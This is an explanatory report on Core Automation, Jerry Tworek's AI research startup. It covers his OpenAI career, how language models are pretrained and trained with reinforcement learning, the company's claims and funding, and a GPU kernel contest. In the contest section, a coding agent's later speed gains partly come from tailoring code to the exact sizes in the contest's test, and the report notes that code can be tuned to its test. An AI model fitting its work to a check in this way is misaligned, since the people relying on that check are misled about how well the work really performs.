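# Core Automation: Jerry Tworek's plan to automate AI research

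## The company, its founder and how AI models are trained

Core Automation is an AI research company in San Francisco. Jerry Tworek, a former vice president of research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched it publicly in April 2026. It aims to build "the most automated AI lab in the world", according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, and it wants to automate its own research first. Joanne Jang, a former general manager at OpenAI, may be another founder. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Ex-OpenAI VP Launches Core Automation*, which relays a Business Insider story, names her as one.

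Core Automation also wants to replace the process used to train nearly every leading language model, and the network design those models use. In that process, a developer trains the model on an enormous body of text, trains it further by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, then freezes it and releases it. Tworek himself led much of the work that made the reward step so important.

### Jerry Tworek

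Tworek earned bachelor's and master's degrees in applied mathematics at the University of Warsaw, finishing in 2013, according to The Org's *Jerry Tworek*. He then spent five years in Amsterdam as a quantitative researcher, building strategies for trading futures, and that job led to his interest in reinforcement learning (the reward step), according to TrendForce's *OpenAI Loses Key Reasoning Leader Jerry Tworek* (2026).

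Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had about thirty employees, according to the Core Memory podcast episode *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026). He first worked on neural program synthesis, the use of neural networks to write computer programs, but the earliest project on his own list is a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube. The team trained the network controlling the hand in simulation, then transferred it to the physical hand. In *Jerry Tworek's Homepage*, he takes credit for one of the project's core breakthroughs.

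Tworek next worked on models that write code. He writes that he carried out every stage of the research behind the model that powered GitHub Copilot, the programming assistant released in June 2021, and trained the model himself. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) marks him as one of six equal contributors, which supports the view that he had a large role. The paper introduced Codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT models with extra training on 159 gigabytes of Python code. To test it, the team wrote 164 small programming problems by hand, each with a set of unit tests, which are short checks that run a program and compare its output with the right answer. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on a single try, while GPT-3, an earlier general-purpose model, solved none.

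Tworek's best-known work is on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. OpenAI released a preview of the first, o1, in September 2024, and the larger o3 in April 2025. On his homepage, Tworek says he led the team that researched how to use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. In its credits for o1, OpenAI lists seven people as leaders of the reasoning research and labels only Tworek "overall".

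TrendForce repeats the title "Father of Reasoning Models" from Chinese media, along with the statement that Tworek led the deployment of GPT-5 in 2025. On his own page, Tworek lists GPT-5 among his work but says only that its reasoning model is "heavily based on o3". His leadership of the research is well documented, but OpenAI also names 21 other people as foundational contributors to o1. He calls himself a "research lead" on his homepage, while "vice president of research" comes from press coverage, including Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*. His last job was running the "Reasoning Models" team, as The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years* reported.

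Tworek announced on January 5, 2026 that he was leaving OpenAI, saying he wanted to do kinds of research that were hard to do there. He used to believe that his own method, large-scale reinforcement learning, was the last missing piece of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of the mental work people do. He now thinks it did not get the field to AGI, according to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese report on his new venture.

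### What a language model is made of

A language model is a very long calculation. It takes in text as numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for every possible next word. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. They store everything the model has learned, and training adjusts them. The largest Codex model had 12 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights.

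Nearly all leading models organize that calculation using a design called the transformer. Its central operation is attention. For each word in a text, the network scores the words before it and mixes in information from those that score highly. In "Anna thanked the nurse because she had stayed late", a trained network can use attention to connect "she" with "nurse". Because the network compares every word with every earlier word, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. This is one reason people look for designs that scale better.

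Few have succeeded in changing the design of AI models much. Vedder writes in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that Google researchers invented the transformer, OpenAI refined it into the form used for GPT-2 in 2019, and architecture has since "mostly taken a back seat" to data, scale and training objectives. In an interview summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, Tworek also says the industry picked one design and has been enlarging it ever since.

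### One model, from random numbers to release

Suppose a model should be able to write a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. Most people remember that every fourth year is one, but fewer remember that a century year counts only if it is divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not.

**Pretraining.** The weights start out random, and the model's output is noise. Training software feeds in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at every point it compares the model's probabilities with the token that really comes next. Suppose the text is somebody's leap-year function. It has just tested whether 4 divides the year, and the next token is "and", which introduces the century exception. The model gives "and" a probability of 0.2. The error, which researchers call the loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

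loss = −ln(0.2) ≈ 1.6

With a probability of 0.6, the loss would have been about 0.5. The software calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves every weight a tiny step that way. It repeats this for the next piece of text, and for trillions of tokens after that. The weights come to encode the rule about centuries, which nobody typed in, because it improves the predictions.

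Most of this text comes from the web, and much of it is junk. Vedder cites Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which shrank from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes after researchers removed repeated passages, cookie notices, placeholders and the like.

How much pretraining helps depends on the training that follows. Chen and colleagues expected Codex to benefit from starting with a pretrained GPT model instead of random weights. Training was faster, but the final result was no better. They guessed that the code dataset was so large that the pretrained start stopped mattering. This is one result on one narrow skill, so we can't conclude from it that a general model could do without pretraining.

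**Reinforcement learning.** After pretraining, the model is good at continuing text plausibly, but plausible text can be wrong. A lot of the leap-year code on the web omits the century exception, so the model will often omit it too.

Next, the developer gives the model a task with a check attached. The model must write a leap-year function that gives the right answer for 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. It makes eight attempts. Two pass, and the other six fail on 1900 because they test only whether the year is divisible by 4. In one common version of the method, each passing attempt gets a reward of 1 and each failing attempt gets 0, so the average is 0.25. The software then raises the probability of every token in the two passing attempts, in proportion to how far they beat the average (+0.75), and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other six (−0.25). It does this by changing the weights,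 as in pretraining, but the changes depend on whether the model's own attempts worked instead of on text that a person wrote.

The method needs some successes to start from. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model doesn't change. This was less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a model that usually fails at a problem can often solve it at least once in many tries. Codex solved 28.8% of its problems in one try, but when Chen and colleagues drew 100 tries per problem, at least one was correct for 70.2% of them. A model that solves a problem only 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries. Codex had no reinforcement learning in that paper, but reinforcement learning can use such rare successes when unit tests identify them.

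A reasoning model writes out its working before its answer, and the reward reinforces both. If attempts that try the year 1900 before finishing pass more often, the model becomes more likely to try 1900, even though that step isn't rewarded separately. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how o1 learned through reinforcement learning to break problems into smaller steps and correct its errors.

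**Static deployment.** The developer tests the model, copies its weights onto many servers and opens the service. The weights then stay fixed, so every user gets the same model, and it learns nothing more until the developer trains a new version.

Developers have good reasons to freeze a model. They test one particular set of weights, and the results would become less informative the more the model changed. Further training on new material can also make a network worse at things it could do before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

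### What happens when a user corrects the model

An accountant asks our model for a function that says which quarter of the financial year a date falls in. The model writes one that starts the year in January. The accountant replies that their company's financial year starts in April. The model apologizes, corrects the function and uses April for the rest of the conversation.

It looks as if the model has learned something, and in a sense it has. But the weights are exactly what they were before. At each step the model computes

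P(next token | text so far, weights)

and the correction has changed only the text so far. The accountant's message is now part of the input, attention picks it up, and the output shifts. When the accountant opens a new conversation the next morning, the text is empty again, the weights are the same, and the model is back to January. A colleague who asked the same question during the first conversation would have got January too.

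Many products partly make up for this with a memory feature, which saves a note ("financial year starts in April") and pastes it into later conversations. That helps a lot, but it changes only the text given to the model, not its weights. The developer may also use some conversations to train the next model. The correction might then affect the new model's weights months later, along with millions of others, making it slightly more likely to ask when the financial year starts. The new model is unlikely to have learned this company's calendar.

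Tworek says in the interview that humans, unlike AI models, have no separate learning mode and do everything at the same time. He wants models to use continual learning instead, where the weights keep changing with use.

### Agents and neolabs

An agent is a model connected to tools and left to take many steps towards a goal. The model writes a command, for example to run a program or search the web. Ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before writing its next command. *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* describes two OpenAI models with full access to the tools in ChatGPT. A month after o3, OpenAI released an agent built on that model, again named Codex, which can propose finished changes to a body of code on its own. Core Automation is counting on agents to do research. Today's agents also generally run on frozen weights, so an agent that spends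 a day finding out why an experiment keeps crashing will start the next day without that knowledge, unless it left itself notes.

A neolab is a new, heavily funded AI research company, often founded by well-known people from the big labs. The Decoder groups Core Automation with Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence, both led by former OpenAI executives, and says they share a belief that progress now depends on fundamentally new approaches. They can raise a lot of money on that belief. Flapping Airplanes, which wants to train AI with less data and computing power, was about a year old or less when it raised $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). Mirendil, a startup founded by Anthropic veterans, raised $200 million at a $1 billion valuation in June (Axios, 2026).

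Some neolabs compete closely with Core Automation. Discovery Loop's *Continuous Exploration* describes a plan by Jeff Dean and three other prominent researchers to automate the cycle of scientific experiments. The company plans to start with machine-learning research and be its own first customer. Oak Lab wants to build agents that never stop learning from experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, one of its founders is Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Core Automation is working on both automated research and continual learning.

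### Main events in 2026

- **January 5:** Tworek announces that he is leaving OpenAI after nearly seven years.
- **January 22:** The podcast Core Memory publishes its interview with him about the departure.
- **April:** Tworek launches Core Automation publicly.
- **By May:** The company closes a first round of $100 million at a $1 billion valuation, according to Sacra's *Core Automation*.
- **May:** The company is in early talks to raise $300 million to $500 million at a valuation of about $4 billion, also according to Sacra.
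- **August 13:** Axios (2026) reports a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in which the company seeks up to $500 million.

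## What Core Automation says it will do

Core Automation described its plans in a pitch to investors in January 2026, at its public launch in April, and in a talk Tworek gave that summer. Between January and April, its emphasis shifted from a model that never stops learning to a lab that does its own research.

These claims all come from the company, which made them mostly to potential investors and recruits. They are good evidence of what the founders intend to work on, and outsiders can hold the founders to them, but they are poor evidence that the work will succeed. Tworek's judgment carries more weight than most people's because of his record at OpenAI, though he built that record on the methods he now wants to replace.

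### The January pitch

The Information, a technology news site, reported on the pitch, and other outlets repeated the details. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, Tworek wants to build models that need 100 times less data and learn continually from experience, which he considers essential for AGI.

If a developer today trains a model on 15 trillion tokens of text, Core Automation would have to reach the same ability with 150 billion, which is still about 1.5 million books of 100,000 tokens each. Flapping Airplanes, another startup, thinks people need 100,000 to 1,000,000 times less data than today's models to learn the same amount. If that's right, a hundredfold gain would still leave models 1,000 to 10,000 times less data-efficient than people.

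The hundredfold figure is the most testable claim in the pitch, but a test would have to account for other ways to use less text. A developer can show the model the same text many times, which uses more computing power in place of more data. A developer can also have an existing model write practice material, which indirectly supplies data that the existing model has already learned from. A fair test would give an ordinary transformer 100 times as much text as the new system, count machine-written text as data, report the compute each one used, and compare them on tasks the company did not choose.

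Continual learning requires data efficiency. If an accountant tells a model once that their financial year starts in April, the model has to learn this from a single sentence to store it in its weights, whereas pretraining can draw on many examples of a common fact such as the leap-year rule.

According to AI CERTs' *AI Startup Funding*, the pitch also named the model Ceres, a single system that would keep learning while customers use it. The company would reconsider how models train, "up to and including gradient descent", the repeated small changes to the weights that lower the loss. Pretraining and reinforcement learning both depend on gradient descent, so replacing it would be a deeper change than replacing either of them. The evidence for both details is weak, because AI CERTs sells professional certificates and its post retells The Information's story.

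If the accountant's correction changes the weights of a model shared by all customers, users at other companies may start getting April too. To prevent this, Core Automation would have to keep some separate weights for each customer or teach the model which facts apply to whom.

In the longer term, the company plans for AI agents to develop products ranging from industrial automation to "self-replicating factories", bio-machines and eventually the terraforming of planets. These plans are too far from its current work to test.

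### What changed by April

The launch came with a more sober description.

| Part of the plan | January pitch | April launch |
|---|---|---|
| New architectures | Yes, needing far less data | Yes, scaling better than transformers |
| New learning algorithms | Yes, perhaps without gradient descent | Yes, going beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning |
| 100 times less data | Yes | Not mentioned |
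| Continual learning | Yes, in a model called Ceres | Not mentioned |
| AI agents | Would develop products | Would do the lab's own research |
| Factories, bio-machines, terraforming | Long-term aims | Not mentioned |

The April column is based on a short news report by The Decoder, and the reporter may simply have left out any missing items. The absence of continual learning therefore doesn't show that Core Automation has given up on it. Still, the hundredfold figure was the easiest promise to check, and the reported launch claims include no number to replace it.

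The biggest addition to the plan is the automated lab. In January, agents were a long-term way to make products, but by April the company's first project was to have them do its own research. Sacra's *Core Automation automating its research* describes agents that would review the literature, set up experiments, run evaluations and fix bugs, so that one researcher could supervise far more experiments. The company could later sell that ability to others. This is an investment analyst's plausible reading of the plan, and Core Automation has not necessarily committed to those tasks.

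### How to test the launch claims

The launch description contains five claims, and some could be true while others are false.

Core Automation's premise is that larger models trained on more data will not deliver the next big advance. In January, Tworek said that current architectures can still improve, but only within limits. By April, according to The Decoder, he was saying that deep learning research "is done". That is hard to reconcile with founding a company to do more of it, unless he means research on current architectures.

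The premise can be tested only if somebody says beforehand what counts as a big advance. Otherwise, either side can reclassify any result afterwards. Tworek could name a task that he expects larger transformers never to do, and he would be wrong if one did it. He would look right if developers gave transformers ten times as much compute and gained little on the task, while a new method did much better with the same compute.

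Core Automation also says that new learning algorithms can go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and that some architectures can scale better than transformers. One good example would prove either claim. Failed attempts can't disprove them, because a later attempt might work, but they could disprove the narrower claim that Core Automation will find such an algorithm or architecture before its money runs out.

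For a learning algorithm, a good example would be a model that clearly outperforms a conventionally trained one on many kinds of task, using the same architecture, data and compute. "Going beyond" the current methods is a loose phrase that could mean adding a useful stage after reinforcement learning or finding a method that makes pretraining unnecessary, which would be a far bigger result.

For an architecture, scaling better is a stricter standard than being better. Suppose training can remove part of a model's error, and that this part shrinks with computing power C as follows:

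transformer: error ∝ C^(−0.05)

rival: error ∝ C^(−0.06)

Suppose also that the rival and the transformer perform equally well at the starting amount of compute. With 10 times as much compute, the rival matches a transformer with about 16 times as much, so it saves a factor of 1.6. With 10,000 times as much, it matches a transformer with about 63,000 times as much, so it saves a factor of 6.3. Another design might save a factor of 1.6 at every size. In the small experiment, it would look identical to the rival. Only a series of increasingly expensive experiments can distinguish the two, and a small lab can afford far fewer of those than Google can.

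Scaling can also refer to text length. When a text doubles in length, a transformer needs four times as many comparisons. A design that needed only twice as many would scale better in this sense, even if it were no more capable on short texts.

The fourth claim is that small teams with capable agents can do work that used to take entire organizations, which includes the work that supports the research. Judging by the credits for o1, a fairly small group at OpenAI did much of the central research, but the company supplied the computers, the pretrained models and the engineers who kept everything running. To confirm the claim, Core Automation would have to produce a result that leading labs recognize as frontier research, and disclose its total headcount and compute. Hiring several hundred people first would count against the claim.

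If a team of twenty relies on agents that OpenAI or Anthropic built, thousands of other people have contributed to its results. The team may be remarkably productive, but it hasn't shown that frontier AI can be built without large organizations.

The last claim is that automating the lab's work feeds back into its research, because better agents find better methods, which make better agents. Evidence for this would be an improvement, found largely by agents, that helped the next agents find improvements faster on the same compute. Cheaper research alone would not confirm it. If the agents kept getting better but useful findings came no faster, or came faster only when the company bought more chips, the feedback would be weak or absent.

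Core Automation will find this harder to measure than an older lab would. It set out to automate its research from the start, so it has no long record of how fast its people worked without agents. It could instead randomly assign some projects to people working with little or no help from agents and compare the results, but that would deliberately slow down part of a young company.

### Tworek on checking the agents' work

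Tworek said more about automated research in the summer at Auto Research Build Day, an event for developers. According to *Jerry Tworek & Core Automation*, from the newsletter of the event's host, AGI House, his main point was that agents are getting better at writing code and running experiments, and they generate more ideas than people can inspect. The bottleneck therefore moves from generating ideas to verification, which means checking whether a result is correct and holds up outside the test that produced it.

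A made-up example shows why this is plausible. Suppose 1 in 100 ideas for improving a model helps. A quick experiment catches 90% of the good ideas, but it also passes 5% of the useless ones by chance. From 1,000 ideas, the lab gets 9 real improvements and about 50 false ones. If agents raise the number of ideas to 100,000, the lab gets 900 real improvements and about 5,000 false ones, and somebody has to tell them apart. The ratio of real to false improvements stays the same, but a more accurate experiment would raise it. If the experiment passed only 0.5% of the useless ideas, the original 1,000 would yield 9 real improvements and about 5 false ones.

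Tworek also said that "the era of evals is done". An eval is a set of tasks with a score, such as the programming problems in the Codex paper. AGI House's newsletter explains that fixed tests helped for a while, but the real test is increasingly whether a deployed system works in people's actual jobs and keeps improving outside the benchmark. Only the short quotations are Tworek's own words. No recording of the talk has surfaced, so it's unclear how literally he meant the remark.

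Taken literally, it would cause problems for his own company. Research is a loop of choosing an idea, coding it, running the experiment, judging the result and choosing again. An agent that repeats this loop thousands of times can't wait weeks for users to react to each result, so it needs some kind of automatic score, which is a form of eval. If Core Automation isn't selling anything yet, as Sacra's account suggests, its only deployment is in its own lab, and the live feedback would come from a few researchers judging tools they built themselves.

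According to a machine-written summary of an August interview, Tworek also predicted that AI research will be fully automated within two years. No recording or transcript of that interview has surfaced either, so the wording and scope of the forecast are uncertain. "Fully automated" could mean that agents carry out every step of an experiment, or that nobody needs to direct them. The second meaning seems to conflict with another line that AGI House quotes from his talk: "There is no way to outsource your understanding."

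### The GPU Mode contest

In June 2026 Core Automation worked on an automated research contest with GPU Mode, a community of programmers who write code for graphics chips. The contest is a concrete example of what agents can do when results are easy to check. A contestant, sankalp, wrote a detailed account of it in *Auto-research with codex*.

Contestants had to write a faster kernel, which is a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The kernel had to perform a standard calculation called QR decomposition, which splits a square grid of numbers, A, into two others:

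A = QR

The columns of Q are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, and R has only zeros below its diagonal.

The contest's required method clears one column at a time. In sankalp's example, the first column is (12, 6, −4), which has length 14. The program finds a mirror that reflects this column onto (−14, 0, 0), making the two lower entries zero. It then reflects the other columns in the same mirror and moves on to the next column. Each mirror depends on the one before, so the program can't calculate them all at once, and graphics chips are fast only when they can do many things at once. The classic solution is to calculate the mirrors for a narrow block of 32 or 64 columns, combine them, and apply them to the rest of the grid in a few large multiplications.

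The task suits an agent well because agents could submit code and read the results without help. A program rebuilt Q from each submission, checked that Q and R were correct, and timed the correct submissions on grids of several sizes. The task may also have appealed to Core Automation for a practical reason, since sankalp notes that related calculations appear in several newer optimizers, the algorithms that determine how training changes the weights.

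The contestant, sankalp, came 12th out of 183 with modest experience of graphics chips and no professional work in the field. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did much of the work using the model GPT-5.5, sometimes running overnight without supervision. Over 14 days, sankalp made more than 1,500 submissions. The average time fell from about 419 milliseconds, for a general-purpose library routine, to 1.8 milliseconds, a 232-fold speedup. This is sankalp's result and does not measure how well Core Automation's own agents work.

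Early progress was very fast. Within a day, the time for the most heavily weighted size had fallen to 5 milliseconds. Once the overall average reached about 3 milliseconds, the agent began to get stuck and kept adjusting settings and trying small variations on one idea.

Part of the trouble was that sankalp compared every new version with the best one so far. A very different design usually starts out slower, so the agent discarded it before it could improve. Keeping three to five candidates instead of one helped, as did asking Claude for ideas, telling the agent to take more risks, and stepping in when it had made no progress for a long time. sankalp concluded that current models struggle with new ideas and "research taste", the sense of which experiment to try next.

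Tworek expects nearly the opposite bottleneck, with many ideas and too little capacity to check them, whereas this agent could check its ideas instantly but ran short of them. Both can be true, because the organizers had solved most of the checking problem before the contest began. One contestant's experience with one model is weak evidence, and newer models may get stuck less. But it suggests that a lab with fast, reliable checks could again be limited by a shortage of good ideas.

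Even for kernels, passing an automatic check is only part of verification. The abstract of the MLSys talk *When AI Starts Writing Systems Code* describes kernels as a good target for AI because they are verifiable, but says very few AI-generated kernels are reliable enough for production without significant human supervision. One reason may be that code can be tuned to its test. Some of sankalp's later gains came from tailoring the code to the exact grid sizes in the contest's test, which makes sense in a contest but doesn't guarantee the same speed on other sizes.

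### What the company has published

A search in early December 2026, about eight months after the launch, found no research paper, released model or commercial product from Core Automation. The best-documented technical work with its name attached is the contest, which was about faster code for a known calculation and did not test a new learning algorithm or architecture.

Core Automation plans to automate its own lab first, so its lack of a product is unsurprising. Its lack of papers matters more, because outsiders have no experiments from the company to check any of its five claims against. That doesn't mean the research is going badly, since eight months is a short time to replace gradient descent and AI companies often keep their best methods secret.

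## Reports and filings on its staff and funding

Core Automation has reportedly raised $100 million in a single round that closed by May 2026. All larger sums in the press are amounts it was trying to raise. The company doesn't appear to have announced any of these figures, and only the most recent one comes from an official document.

| Reported in 2026 | Amount | Status | Valuation | Where the figure comes from |
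|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $500 million to $1 billion | Sought | Not reported | Company materials seen by The Information |
| By May | $100 million | Reportedly raised | $1 billion | Press reports that name no source |
| May | $300 million to $500 million | Sought, in early talks | About $4 billion | Press reports that name no source |
| August 13 | Up to $500 million | Sought | Not reported | Filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), via Axios |

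### Money sought and money raised

The January target first appeared in The Information's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher's Startup Targets Up to $1 Billion in Funding*. According to AI CERTs, The Information had seen internal company materials containing the figure. If that's right, the materials are good evidence of how much Tworek asked for, but they don't show how much investors were willing to put in.

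The first round brought in between a tenth and a fifth of that target. Investors may have been unwilling to invest the full sum, or Tworek may have taken a small amount quickly, planning to raise more later at a higher price. The talks in May fit the second explanation better. The Decoder's *AI money keeps flowing as Deepseek plans record raise* names the chipmaker Nvidia as a backer, and Sacra adds two venture capital firms, Spark Capital and Accel. Nobody has publicly identified a lead investor, who normally negotiates the price for the others.

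Sacra gives the company's "most recent reported valuation" as about $4 billion, but also says this was the target for a round still under discussion. The last valuation at which anyone has reportedly invested is $1 billion.

The August figure has the best source, but Axios reports only the maximum and doesn't say which form the company filed. It was probably a Form D, the usual notice for a private sale of shares, which companies file within 15 days of the first sale, according to Innolope's *NovaCore Core Assets INC.Amended*. The form lists the size of the offering separately from the amount sold so far, which can be much smaller. NovaCore, an unrelated company in Colorado, reported raising $57,500 of a $175 million offering, or about 0.03%.

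If Core Automation did file a Form D, at least one investor had probably bought shares by mid-August, and the form would show how much money had come in but not the valuation, which Form D doesn't require. By early December, neither the filing nor any report that the round had closed had appeared, so the round's terms are unknown. The August round is probably the one under discussion in May, since the upper limits match, so adding the two together would probably count the same money twice. If the August round closed in full, it and the first round would total $600 million, which is within the range Tworek reportedly wanted in January.

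Leaked figures for unfinished funding rounds deserve some caution, even when the original reporter is good. In September, The Information reported that Thinking Machines Lab was raising money, and most outlets repeated a figure of $1 billion. The Information later changed its figure to $5 billion to $6 billion, but the outlets that had repeated the old one didn't update it, according to The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports*. Other leaks are roughly right. The Decoder relayed a report that Mirendil, a startup from Anthropic veterans, was negotiating to raise $175 million at a $1 billion valuation, and the company later raised $200 million at that valuation.

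### When the company began

Some reports date the company to January and others to late March. AI CERTs writes that Tworek began fundraising only weeks after incorporating. He announced his departure from OpenAI on January 5, so this would put the incorporation in January. Fast AI Jobs' *Core Automation jobs, careers, and hiring context* (2026) gives late March. In May, The Decoder wrote that Tworek had founded the company "just six weeks ago", which points to late March or early April.

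The later date most likely refers to the public launch or the weeks just before it. The Decoder had already described Core Automation as founded when it covered the January pitch, so by then the company was at least a named project with a founder seeking money, though it may not have been a legal entity yet. An incorporation record would settle the question, but none has turned up.

### The founding team

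Tworek is the chief executive. His co-founder Rohan Anil helped lead pretraining for Gemini, Google's family of AI models, according to 机器之心. Anil has also spent years working on optimization algorithms, model architectures and the computing systems they run on.

The two founders come from reinforcement learning and pretraining, the two main stages of current training, which they now want to go beyond. Anil's background especially suits the most radical part of the plan, replacing gradient descent. Gradient descent is an optimization algorithm, and replacing it requires an expert in what it does well.

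Anil also argues that an architecture has no practical value if it can't run efficiently on real hardware. New designs often fail this way. A design that needs half as many calculations as a transformer could easily be slower if the chip has to do them one after another. Core Automation has therefore put its architecture, optimization and systems engineers in one team, so that the people who propose a design work with the people who have to make it fast.

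It is less clear whether Joanne Jang, a former OpenAI general manager, is a founder. Tech Jacks Solutions names her as one, but 机器之心 covers someone else's conversation with "the two founders", meaning Tworek and Anil. Jang may be a third founder who didn't take part. Her job at the company isn't public, but her experience as a general manager would be most useful for turning research into products customers will buy.

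Tworek has described one such product, a "company brain" that would hold all of a company's information and that employees would use through their terminals. He wants to build it first for Core Automation, which would serve as the blueprint. This description comes from 许's article *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化*, on a Chinese financial news site, which includes a translated transcript of an interview with Tworek.

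Tworek's comments in the transcript also explain why a lab devoted to automation would spend money on famous researchers. He says people at Core Automation still supply most of the insights and choose the direction, while agents carry out the experiments. In his experience, agents follow clear instructions very well, but their own research ideas are usually poor. He expects human researchers to matter for at least two more years. In the article's summary, this becomes "only" two years, followed by complete automation, which is a much bolder forecast.

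Little is publicly known about the rest of the staff. The Decoder lists their fields at launch as frontier models, optimization and systems engineering, but names no one besides Tworek. Axios reported in August that the company had gathered significant talent from labs including Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Fast AI Jobs listed no open positions on August 6, but job boards can easily miss openings, and companies like this often recruit through personal contacts.

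No reports naming people who have joined or left the company since its launch have turned up. No headcount has turned up either, and outsiders would need one to test the company's claim about small teams.

### How its funding compares

Several other new labs have similar aims, and some have raised far more.

| Company | Reportedly raised in 2026 | Overlap with Core Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Core Automation | $100 million | |
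| Noeri | $110 million | AI that improves itself |
| Flapping Airplanes | $180 million, then $1 billion | Learning from far less data |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | Automating machine-learning research |

Noeri is the closest in size. Two Stanford professors, Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, co-founded it, and its investors include Menlo and Nvidia, according to *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (Dina, 2026). Flapping Airplanes, which like Core Automation has considered replacing gradient descent, raised its first $180 million from GV, Sequoia and Index. It later reached a valuation of $6 billion, 50% more than Core Automation was reportedly seeking in May.

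Discovery Loop is probably the most direct competitor, and the evidence for its funding is much better than for Core Automation's. Its chief executive announced the $1.2 billion and the main investors in *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026). The company had 43 people three months after launch, so it raised about $28 million per person. It says it has run more than 5,000 automated loops in which agents try to improve its models and systems, according to *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026), though that count doesn't show how many of them worked. Core Automation, which launched four months earlier, has published no comparable figure.

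At least one other first round has come close to $1.2 billion. Ineffable Intelligence, a British lab, raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, according to Fortune (2026). Core Automation has reportedly raised $100 million, which is modest by comparison, and even a full $500 million would give it only about half as much as Discovery Loop.

Tworek doesn't plan to outspend his competitors. In the transcript, he says that a new lab can't win by hiring researchers to train transformers in competition with OpenAI and Anthropic. He hopes that cheap coding agents will let a smaller lab try architectures that used to be too expensive to test. It's unclear whether this would make up for having less computing power, but the plan makes Core Automation depend more on making a discovery than a better-funded lab does.

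### What a valuation measures

A startup's valuation comes from the price of the shares it has just sold. If investors pay $100 million for 10% of a company, the whole company is "worth" $1 billion, even though nobody has offered to buy the other 90%. (This counts the new money as part of the company's value, which is called a post-money valuation. A pre-money valuation leaves it out, and the reports on Core Automation don't say which kind they mean.)

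The price depends on what investors think the shares could be worth one day, and they don't need to think success is likely. Suppose they believe Core Automation has a 4% chance of becoming a $100 billion company and will otherwise be worth nothing:

0.04 × $100 billion + 0.96 × $0 = $4 billion

Suppose the company would be worth $100 billion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. Ignoring the years of waiting and the shares sold in later rounds, $4 billion would be a fair price if investors gave it a 4% chance of success, and $1 billion would be fair at 1%. So the valuation could quadruple because investors became slightly more hopeful, or because they expected somebody else to pay even more in the next round. It could also rise because they came to think that any successful AI company would be worth more, even if their opinion of Tworek's research hadn't changed.

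Venture investors usually buy preferred shares. If the company is sold cheaply, these shares entitle them to get their money back before the founders and employees get anything. That protection makes paying a high price less risky, so a headline valuation tends to overstate what the company's ordinary shares are worth.

Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, the lab co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at $5 billion in September 2024. Five months later it was reportedly raising money at a valuation of more than $30 billion and still had no revenue, according to Fortune (2025).

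Nvidia's investment is even weaker evidence that the research is promising. Sacra points out that Nvidia often invests in startups that are likely to buy its chips, so it can gain from Core Automation's spending even if the new learning algorithms never work. Nvidia has also backed a competing lab, Noeri, and was reportedly going to supply about half the money for another, Thinking Machines, so it doesn't have to believe in any one of them to invest.

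Tworek says in the transcript that his team's attempts to scale up reinforcement learning at OpenAI brought no large gains for a long time. When the first signs appeared that it might work, Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the team more chips to find out how far it would go. Core Automation's investors, by contrast, have had to pay before any public sign that its research might work. They may have seen private results, in which case outsiders could infer a little about the research from the price. But the reported target rose from $1 billion to about $4 billion within weeks, which gave a new lab very little time to make a discovery that would justify the increase.

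## The argument that current training methods fall short, and the replies

With no published research from Core Automation, the case for it rests mostly on an argument that Tworek made in two podcast interviews in January 2026, the month he left OpenAI. One was with Core Memory and the other with Unsupervised Learning. Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Scaling gives predictable gains, but mainly on the kinds of task a model practised in training.
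2. A model that fails at something new has no good way to use the failure to update what it knows.
3. A general intelligence must be able to do this, because it will meet problems its developer never prepared it for.
4. General intelligence therefore needs continual learning, which pretraining and reinforcement learning followed by frozen weights don't provide.

In the Core Memory interview, as The Decoder summarized it, Tworek said that scaling works and that transformers can still improve. He expects AGI by 2029, but he thinks getting there will take continual learning and multimodal perception, the ability to take in things like images and sound as well as text.

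Some evidence suggests that gains are concentrated on what developers train for. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of AI progress and found strong evidence that three had sped up, driven by reasoning models. The exception was a measure that reinforcement learning had hardly targeted. That fits Tworek's view, though a single measure is limited evidence.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is more optimistic about transfer between skills. He told Unsupervised Learning in an interview that mathematical reasoning definitely transfers to AI research (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*). But his evidence is that many of OpenAI's best human researchers trained as mathematicians, which doesn't tell us much about models.

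### Learning from failure

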